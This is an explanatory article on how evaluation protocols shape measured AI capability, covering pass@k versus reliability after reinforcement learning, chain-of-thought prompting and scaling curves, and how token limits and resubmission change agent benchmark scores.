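Dragoi and colleagues' clearest case is a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers in the test set. Before reinforcement learning, their instruction-tuned model solved 100% of the problems when given 8,192 attempts at each, but blind guessing would have solved 99% with 128 attempts. On a harder version of the problems, this model was well ahead of the models trained with reinforcement learning when the threshold for solving a problem was below 1% of attempts correct, but its lead disappeared at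 2.5%. Averaged over five kinds of problem, it answered 1.1% of problems correctly in at least 80% of attempts (Cover@0.8), compared with 12% to 23% after training by various methods.

I think each side is right about a different kind of capability. Yue and colleagues' hand checks and coding results show that the base models' rare successes are often real solutions. But a problem that a model solves once in 200 attempts is only within its reachable capability, not its reliable capability, and the trained models are clearly more capable when judged on reliability.

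### Changes in both directions

Later experiments show that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy of the Qwen model on both maths and code. They drew 1,024 samples per question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. BoxNet, in the last two rows, is a planning task about moving coloured boxes.

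| Benchmark | Model and training | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | Qwen, maths | 27 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 (30 questions) | Qwen, maths | 23 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 (30 questions) | Gemma, maths | 20 | 18 |
| CodeContests (377 questions) | Qwen, maths | 238 | 240 |
| CodeContests (377 questions) | Qwen, maths and code | 238 | 228 |
| BoxNet (100 questions) | Qwen, maths | 34 | 51 |
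| BoxNet (100 questions) | Gemma, maths | 16 | 30 |

The AIME changes are too small to support any conclusion. Qwen's results changed on four questions, and on three the more successful version had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 samples. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would average about one correct answer in 1,024 samples. Cheng and colleagues also found no statistically significant change for either year.

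Some of the other changes can't be luck. On one CodeContests problem, the Qwen base model was right in 375 of 1,024 samples, but after training on maths and code it was never right, because all its programs ran too slowly. On another problem, the same training raised the count from 0 to 74. On one BoxNet puzzle, Gemma went from 0 correct plans to 749. Gemma solved more of the BoxNet puzzles at least once, but its average success rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3% because it became less reliable on those it could already solve.

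Cheng and colleagues suggest that training changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. Under this explanation, a model can solve new problems within 1,024 attempts without learning a new strategy, because training made a rare but useful one more common. It can also stop solving some problems because training suppressed a strategy it still has. When they compared 16 solutions per question from each of the base and trained versions of Qwen, 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy missing from the base model's 16. But 16 samples are too few to tell whether the base model lacked the strategy or just seldom used it.

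In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on what the base model could already do. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit (dropping any carry). All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that required a sequence of two to four operations, even with 64 attempts at each problem.

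Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, because they had no successes to reward. The third, Gemma, improved from 0% to 48% on a single attempt. Qu found in its training logs that it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems before reinforcement learning began. These successes did not show up in its pass@64 of zero, which was measured on other problems. After Qu showed one of the unsuccessful models 100 worked sequences, it scored 6% on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised that score to 45%. Its pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%, so in this case reinforcement learning extended what the model could solve in 64 attempts.

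These models had all the component skills but could not combine them, so whether they "had" the capability depends on the definition. They lacked it by all three definitions above, at least at k = 64, but a hundred examples were enough for two of them to gain some of it.

### Getting one good answer from a base model

If a base model's good answers are rare, a better sampling method might find them without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using power sampling. This method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (they used 4) and rescales the results, so that answers that were already likely become much more likely.

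Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose a model gives the answer "ab" a probability of 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" 0.3 each. The most likely answer starts with *a*, but the most likely first letter is *b*. At the matching temperature, the model would start with *b* 84% of the time. Power sampling compares whole answers, so it would start with *a* 61% of the time.

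Comparing all possible answers would take far too long, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps either the old or the new version according to a rule based on the probability the model assigns to each. It does this ten times before moving to the next block. The process produces one answer without using an answer key.

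| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling brought the base model within four points of the version trained with reinforcement learning in maths, and took it past that version in coding, which the training had not covered. It used about 8.8 times as many tokens per maths answer. Most of the gain (19 of the 25 points on MATH500) came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute. Scoring the base model with ordinary sampling would therefore attribute 29 points to reinforcement learning on this benchmark, although lowering the temperature alone achieves two-thirds of that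 gain.

This is better evidence of a usable capability than a high pass@k, because the user gets one answer and doesn't have to recognise the right one among hundreds. But it is still an average success rate and doesn't show how many problems the model solves dependably.

### Breadth and reliability

A model can also be unreliable across the different ways people word the same request. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had a model rewrite benchmark questions in several ways without changing their meaning. Other models checked the rewrites, and human annotators agreed with those checks on about 97% of a sample. Faghih and colleagues define the accessibility of a question, A, as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A model's accessibility profile is the spread of A across a benchmark.

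Two summaries of the profile suit different needs. Both use A, the share of a question's wordings that the model answers correctly. Access@5 is the average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)⁵, the chance that the model answers at least one of five random wordings correctly. Reliable@5 is the average of A⁵, the chance that it answers all five correctly. If A is 60% for a question, Access@5 for that question is 99% and Reliable@5 is 8%.

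Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility on a benchmark differed by no more than two points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was better on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Many of these reversals were tiny, and only 11 pairs had gaps of more than two points on both measures, but a few were large. On MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average, but Llama 3 8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

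A model's correctness varies more across rewordings of a question than across repeats of the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Across four models and three benchmarks, spreading five attempts over five wordings nearly always raised the chance of at least one success and lowered the chance that all five would succeed. Ordinary pass@k, which repeats one prompt, can therefore understate what a model can do. The paraphrases were machine-written, and real users' wordings may vary more or less.

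The profile also shows what a standard benchmark score can bound. The original wording is one of the wordings tested, so

share solved under every wording ≤ benchmark score ≤ share solved under at least one wording.

On MMLU, the gap between what the model could answer correctly with a suitable wording and what it answered correctly with every wording was 37 points for the median model. A score from one fixed wording falls between these two figures, so it is a lower bound on the first and an upper bound on the second.

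### A perfect selector

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of reachable capability from one model to many. They ran 21 models ten times on each question in 16 benchmarks and calculated how well a hypothetical perfect selector would do. The table gives the reduction in errors relative to the best single model on each benchmark, averaged over the benchmarks.

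| Method | Average accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – |
| Perfect choice of model for each question, made in advance | 88.8% | 54% |
| Perfect choice among one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Perfect choice among ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The full title is misleading in saying that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is a reduction in errors, and it requires 210 answers to every question and a judge that is free and never wrong. The answers alone cost an average of $9.34 per question, compared with $0.17 for the best single model.

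Fowler and colleagues correct for selection from noise when they estimate the best choice of model, but lucky guesses can still raise a perfect judge's score. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options, the best model scored 94.0%, while a perfect judge choosing among one answer from each model scored 100%. If all 21 models had guessed blindly, the same judge would have scored 99.8%.

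Results on tasks that are hard to guess are more informative. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents work at a computer's command line, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 57.4% when a hypothetical perfect judge chose among one attempt from each of 21 models, and to 74.2% with ten attempts from each. Different models evidently succeed on different tasks, and a company with good automatic tests could exploit some of that variation. But no single model could do 74.2% of the tasks, even with ten attempts and a perfect judge, unless it succeeded on every task that any of the others did.

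### Which meaning each use needs

Someone choosing a model for work that nobody will check needs reliable capability, with a high threshold and varied wordings. An ordinary score gives surprisingly little assurance of this. If a model's average success rate is S, the problems below the threshold τ each contribute less than τ to the average, and the others contribute at most 1. It follows that

Cover@τ ≥ (S − τ)/(1 − τ).

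A score of 90% guarantees only that the model solves at least half the problems with at least 80% reliability, and a score of 80% or less guarantees no minimum share.

When answers are easy to check, as with code that has good tests, reachable capability is the right notion, with *k* set to the number of attempts the user will pay for. Faghih and colleagues compared Qwen3 1.7B with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini on a function-calling test. The two had nearly equal average accessibility. The Qwen model succeeded at least once on more of the requests, but it needed an average of 1.92 attempts for each request it could solve, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4-Mini, so the better choice depends on how much a retry costs.

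For misuse, what counts as having a capability depends on the attacker's situation. Someone who can test malicious code in private needs the model to produce a working version only once, so evaluators should look at pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. An attacker whose first failure would raise an alarm needs a reliable model. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful outputs, such as hate speech, a single instance may be enough to cause concern.

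To decide whether to start reinforcement learning, developers need to know whether the model ever succeeds on the training problems within the number of samples drawn during training, as Qu's results with a Gemma model showed.

A scaling curve can use any of the three meanings, as long as every point uses the same one, but the choice affects the slope. Suppose a small model solves each problem 0.5% of the time and a large one 50% of the time. The large model's score would be 49.5 points higher on a chart of default capability (k = 1), but only 0.6 points higher on a chart of reachable capability (k = 1,024).

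## How step-by-step prompting redrew whole scaling curves

When Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, they changed only the worked examples in the prompt. The table shows both versions of one prompt, shortened, with a model's reply to each.

| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Worked question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? | The same |
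| Worked answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5 balls. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6. How many does it have? | The same |
| Model's reply | The answer is 27. (wrong) | The cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, which left 3. It bought 6 more, and 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. (right) |

A language model tends to continue a text in the same style, so after several answers that include working, it writes out its own working even though the prompt contains no instruction to reason.

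Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of maths problems. For the fifth, a multiple-choice set called AQuA, they used four different examples. They tested five model families: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. They did not retrain any of the models.

### Scores by model size

These are the results for three of the families on GSM8K, the school maths problems:

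| Model | Parameters | Standard | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4% | 0.5% | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
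| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, though they scored only 2 to 5% without it. The same prompting roughly tripled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. PaLM's 56.9% also beat the previous record of 55%, which had required fine-tuning GPT-3 on the task and adding a second model to check its answers.

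Wei and colleagues wrote that step-by-step prompting helps only at around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results, it already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA gained much less at a similar size. Whether the method works evidently depends on how a model was trained as well as on its size.

The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Some also repeated themselves or never reached a final answer, so part of their drop in score came from the format of their output. Scores on AQuA, where blind guessing among five options would get about 20%, are good evidence of this. The smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5% with the standard prompt and 8.3% with a chain of thought. Bad reasoning alone would hardly push a model so far below chance, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read.

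The standard prompt is the better protocol for such models. To measure what a model family can do under either prompt, an evaluator should take the higher score at each size, which for PaLM gives 4.9%, 29.9% and 56.9%. The elicitation gap is then zero for the smallest model and 39 points for the largest.

Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong answers from the mid-sized PaLM model to see how greater size helped. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the question, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other causes. The largest model corrected a substantial share of each kind. One question was how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. The mid-sized model multiplied 4 by 6, while the largest converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

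### Three ways a curve can change

Let *g* be the gain from a chain of thought at model size *N*:

g(N) = S(N, chain of thought) − S(N, standard).

If *g* is the same at every size, the whole curve rises but keeps its slope, and a forecaster who had extrapolated the old curve would be wrong by a fixed amount. If *g* grows steadily with size, the slope becomes steeper, and the forecaster's error grows the further ahead they predict. The old curve may also be flat, with *g* zero or negative up to some size and growing after that. The new curve would then climb beyond that size, but a forecaster who had seen only the old curve would have concluded that larger models do no better at the task.

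PaLM's results include an example of each:

| Change | Task | Prompt | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly uniform rise | Sports | Standard | 55.1% | 72.1% | 80.5% |
| | | Chain of thought | 75.2% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| Steeper slope | GSM8K | Standard | 4.9% | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| | | Chain of thought | 4.1% | 29.9% | 56.9% |
| Flat line begins to climb | Last letters | Standard | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
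| | | Chain of thought | 0.2% | 13.4% | 63.0% |

In the sports task, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. In the last-letters task, it must join the final letters of four words after seeing examples with only two words each.

On the sports task, chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by about the same number of points at every model size. The largest model already scored 80.5% without it, so it could gain at most 19.5 points. Chain-of-thought prompting removed 45% of the smallest model's errors and 76% of the largest's, so the benefit grew with size when measured as the share of errors removed.

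On GSM8K, PaLM gained about 7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters with the standard prompt and about 29 with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought slope was about the same from 8 to 62 billion parameters as from 62 to 540 billion, so the climb was steady across the three model sizes. Between the smallest and largest models, the odds of a correct answer grew about fourfold with the standard prompt and 31-fold with a chain of thought, so the steeper slope is not just a result of low scores being squeezed together near zero.

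On the same benchmark, LaMDA with a chain of thought stays below 2% up to 8 billion parameters, then reaches 8.2% and 14.3% at the two larger sizes. GPT-3's curve rises most sharply, but it is the least reliable of the three. Wei and colleagues had to assume the models' sizes, and the largest model came from a later release than the others, so it may have differed in more than size.

### Where the gain was large

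The effect depended heavily on how many steps a problem takes. On a one-step subset of MAWPS, another collection of maths problems, step-by-step prompting left PaLM 540B's score at 94.1% and lowered the largest GPT-3 model's from 90.9% to 88.8%. On a multi-step subset, it raised PaLM's score from 42.2% to 94.7% and GPT-3's from 33.8% to 91.7%. Wei and colleagues' rule of thumb was that a chain of thought helps most when the task needs several steps, the model is large and the standard scaling curve is fairly flat. A flat curve on a multi-step task may therefore result from a poor protocol.

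The gain on GSM8K held across different sets of step-by-step examples. LaMDA 137B scored between 11.1% and 17.6% with seven sets, written by three different people or taken from GSM8K's training data, compared with 6.5% for the standard prompt. Replacing the reasoning with dots or moving it after the answer removed the benefit.

Other tasks were more sensitive to the examples. When LaMDA had to track whether a coin was heads up after several people had or hadn't flipped it, it scored 99.6% with one author's examples and 71.4% with another's. In early trials of reversing a five-item list, two authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

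Some improvements raise small models' scores more than large models', so they don't make the scaling curve steeper. Wei and colleagues used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in each chain of thought. On MAWPS, this raised the 20-billion-parameter UL2 from 19.1% to 42.7%, but PaLM 540B only from 93.3% to 93.5%. UL2 had made more arithmetic errors, and PaLM 540B had little room left to improve.

### Predicting the gain from weaker models

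Wei and colleagues called chain-of-thought reasoning "emergent", meaning that nobody could have predicted its success just by extrapolating from small models. But they tested at most five model sizes in any family, and with so few points a smooth curve can look like a jump. Suppose two prompts both give 1% accuracy on a small model, but with each tenfold increase in training compute, the odds of a correct answer triple under one prompt and grow 20-fold under the other.

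| Training compute, relative to the smallest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds triple at each step | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Odds grow 20-fold at each step | 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |

The second row follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, rises fastest in the middle and levels off near 100%. Accuracy rises by 63 points between two neighbouring models, even though the curve is smooth at every size. Someone who tested only the smallest model would see no difference between the prompts.

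In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined results from 77 public base models in 21 families to get more data points. Training compute alone was a poor common scale because some families get much more out of the same compute than others, so they placed each model by its scores on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, programming and other skills.

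A model that scores well on one of these tests usually scores well on others. Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, a method that finds the few weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a model family, the first combination rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

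They then fitted a logistic curve for accuracy on a target task:

accuracy = h / (1 + e^−(α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃)).

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three combinations, *h* is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1, and *h*, α and the β weights are fitted to the data. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with the standard few-shot prompt and another to scores with eight chain-of-thought examples. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks used to compute S₁, S₂ and S₃, because including it would have made the prediction trivial.

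The fit used 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The other 30 models, all trained with more compute, served as the test. The curves with and without a chain of thought both predicted these models' accuracy well, so the distance between them predicted how much a chain of thought would help. Predictions from training compute or parameter count were less reliable.

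Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and later checked them on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonable, although those for the standard prompt were somewhat off. This is a stronger test than leaving existing models out of the fit, because the researchers could not have adjusted their method to suit results that did not exist.

The success suggests that the size of the gain in large models was much less surprising than it looked in 2022. A researcher who tested both prompts on dozens of weak models could have seen the two curves separating. In the study, Microsoft's small Phi models and the DeepSeek-Coder models began to benefit from a chain of thought earlier than other families, though their gains then grew more slowly.

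The method's forecasts have two limits. It needs the stronger model's scores on other benchmarks, so it can't predict a future model's performance from a compute budget alone. It also needs the weaker models' chain-of-thought scores, which nobody could collect before that technique existed. A forecaster in 2021 with only standard-prompting scores could have drawn the lower curve but not the upper one. The same problem applies to any prompting technique not yet invented.

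### The same comparison on newer models

Evaluators no longer need to write out examples of reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved scores on many benchmarks, although often by less than hand-written examples did. It also reports that chains of thought have begun to work in smaller models as developers fine-tune models for them.

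Aali and colleagues re-tested Stanford's HELM protocol by running six models on seven benchmarks of general and medical questions at temperature 0. Besides HELM's usual zero-shot prompt, they tried the same instruction in a more structured template, that template with a request for reasoning, and two automated methods that search for good prompts. One method chooses worked examples, and the other also rewrites the instruction. Both used training data that excluded the test questions.

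The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the restructured one, 66.2% with a chain of thought and 66.3% with automated optimisation. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the models reason. The chain-of-thought prompt was only 164 tokens longer than HELM's, while the optimised prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer. On MMLU-Pro, where the optimiser had only 70 training questions, one optimised prompt even lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5%.

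| Model | HELM prompt | Restructured prompt | Chain of thought | Best of the prompts tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 73.2% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 59.7% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

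The smallest model gained the most, the opposite of what happened in 2022. That model, Qwen3, has 4 billion parameters, half as many as the PaLM model that a chain of thought did not help. It scored 9.4 points below Llama 3.3 70B with HELM's prompt, but only 5.0 points below with a chain of thought. The two models come from different families, so they do not form a proper scaling curve, but the flatter line between them is enough to show that the steepening Wei and colleagues found is not a fixed property of the technique.

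OpenAI's o3-mini gained at most 2.3 points, and that gain came from the restructured template. Asking it to reason added nothing, because it is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering regardless of the prompt.

The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some of these changes are well within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 0.8 points behind o3-mini to 2.2 points ahead, but each score has a margin of about 2.4 to 3 points. The changes on GSM8K and MedCalc-Bench are clear. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patients' notes, Claude went from 13 points behind o3-mini to level with it.

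Aali and colleagues also capped answers at under 200 tokens. This is short for a hard science problem, so allowing longer answers might have produced larger gains.

### When the technique is part of the model

The result for o3-mini shows why the gain from a chain of thought can be hard to define. The gain is measured against a direct answer, which a model that reasons without being asked may never give. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters by comparing two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

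Many models produced reasoning even when prompted to give only an answer. Across 29 open-weight models, responses to this prompt ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and 63% of a sample of these long responses contained reasoning. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, tested with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition maths problems, its score with a chain of thought was 2.7 points higher than when it was asked to give only an answer, and 16.0 points higher than when it was forced to.

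The two figures fit together. Let *w* be the share of requested answers that are long, and suppose that long answers do as well as a full chain of thought and short ones as well as forced answers. Then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers.

For Qwen4-Max, *w* was 79%, so the formula gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 observed. As *w* approaches 100%, the measured gain approaches zero, even if reasoning still helps the model just as much.

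Whether larger models gain more from a chain of thought also depends on whether the direct answers are requested or forced. Ariel and colleagues looked at eight model series, each released in several sizes. On the competition maths problems, larger models gained more in seven series when measured against requested answers, but in only four against forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, they gained more in six series against requested answers and in all eight against forced ones. Across all the models on GSM8K, those with better direct answers gained less from a chain of thought when measured against requested answers, and more against forced ones. Anyone claiming that reasoning makes a scaling curve steeper or flatter therefore needs to state how the direct answers were obtained.

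The old few-shot prompt now has a different effect. On GSM8K, five examples containing only questions and answers lowered the average requested score by 5.7 points but raised the average forced score by 2.9. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning spontaneously, cutting the share of long answers from 44% to 4%. Wei and colleagues' standard prompt had the same form. It was the ordinary way to question a 2022 base model, but it suppresses reasoning that many current models would otherwise do.

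Once developers train a technique into a model, the model can benefit from it without special prompting. On a chart that always uses a plain zero-shot prompt, the gain from reasoning appears when developers release models that reason by default, although researchers had already obtained much of that gain by prompting older models. The measured elicitation gap for that technique then shrinks, but only because the standard score has risen. Gaps for other techniques can remain or open up. By late 2026, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off, so evaluators can't repeat the original comparison on them in its simple form.

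Making a reasoning model skip its thinking does not always lower its score. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that, as *k* increased, models did as well or better on pass@*k* without their long thinking stage, and used far fewer tokens. With similar token budgets, skipping it was better at most values of *k*. Long reasoning helps mainly when the model has only one or a few attempts.

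### When large models write too much

Explaining everything can also lower a model's score. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, using plain prompts that did not ask for reasoning. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters outscored models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points.

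Hakim then gave those 115 problems to three small models and four large ones with a new prompt that asked for a short answer, such as under 50 words for maths. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The large models' median response length dropped from 197 tokens to 78. Banning reasoning lowered accuracy for both groups, so the large models did need some reasoning, but less than they had been writing. Hakim suggests that human raters may have rewarded thorough answers during post-training and that larger models learned this preference more fully.

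The short-answer prompt put the large models ahead by 7.7 points on GSM8K and 15.9 points on MMLU's science questions. These are the reversals in the paper's title, but they are based on only 13 GSM8K problems and 11 MMLU problems. With the same prompt, the small models' lead on BoolQ, a reading test, grew slightly from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

Hakim's choice of problems and models exaggerates the effect. Large models had done badly on these problems with the original prompt, and some of those failures would probably have disappeared under any new wording. Hakim also picked the large models partly because they tended to overexplain, and acknowledges that the two-thirds reduction in the gap is an upper bound. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the selection had favoured problems on which small models did unusually well, and their scores fell by only 3.1 points.

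Even taken at face value, a gain of 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems would raise a large model's overall score by only about 2 points. Hakim did not test the short-answer prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where cutting the reasoning short might have lowered the large models' overall scores by more than that.

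## How token limits and agent software change measured progress

A chain of thought adds perhaps a page of writing between a question and its answer, but an agent working on a programming task may read files, edit code and run tests for several hours before it submits anything. Evaluators limit the tokens, steps, time or money an agent can use, mostly to control costs, and count the task as failed if the agent reaches the limit before submitting.

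Agents use up a token limit faster than one might expect, because the model normally rereads the whole conversation at every step. If each step adds *c* tokens to the conversation, then in *n* steps the model reads

c + 2c + … + nc = cn(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 1,000 tokens added per step, a limit of 2.5 million tokens runs out after about 70 steps and a limit of 50 million after about 315. An agent that needed 100 steps would fail under the first limit and could succeed under the second, with the same model, prompt and tools. The limit is therefore as much a part of the protocol as the wording of the prompt.

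Sources that publish benchmark scores often don't report the limits set for the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 42 reported no token limit, 47 no time limit and 57 no limit on the number of steps.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

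McFadyen and her co-authors work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five. In all, the study covered 12 different models.

Their protocol differed from a typical one in three ways:

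- Larger budgets: each attempt on the five main benchmarks could use 5 to 30 million tokens.
- Compaction: when the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on.
- Repeated submissions: the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, although the attempt ended if another model judged that it was submitting the same answer over and over.

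Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five of them, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first gain compares the usual token limit with the study's limit, and the second compares the first submission with the best one.

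| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain from larger limit | Gain from resubmitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
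| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together. The gains from a larger token limit also varied a lot between models. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 tasks, the margin reported with the average was 11.0 points, almost as large as the gain.

The small gain on Terminal-Bench depends on the starting point. Terminal-Bench gives each task its own time limit, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues converted the longest limit into 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from there. Most tasks normally get far less, so the gain over an ordinary run is probably larger. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens.

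AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the token limit went from 1 million to 10 million. The figure for maths and academic tasks is about 22%. The summary doesn't specify whether these are relative increases or percentage-point increases. A score of 40% would rise to 50% if the 25% is relative, and to 65% if it means percentage points.

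On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Models had no tools on HealthBench in this study, so they had little to check their answers against. The lack of tools can't be the whole explanation, because models had none on Humanity's Last Exam either, and scores there rose by 11.9 points. HealthBench may depend more on what a model already knows, or the model that graded the answers may have missed improvements.

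The 14.2-point gain from resubmitting on HealthBench doesn't contradict this, because it measures something else. For that comparison, the researchers counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median of 0.38, and they took the best answer from each attempt. Three submissions were enough for 90% of the gain, and several short answers could fit within 16,000 tokens.

Taking the best answer also means the study mostly measures reachable capability. An attempt got full credit if any submission was right, even when the model had no way to tell which one. When the researchers credited only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models kept a correct answer once they had it, so a user could take the last submission.

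Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points if the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points if it wasn't. People who ask a model hard factual questions rarely have an answer key, so their gain would be closer to 9.3 points.

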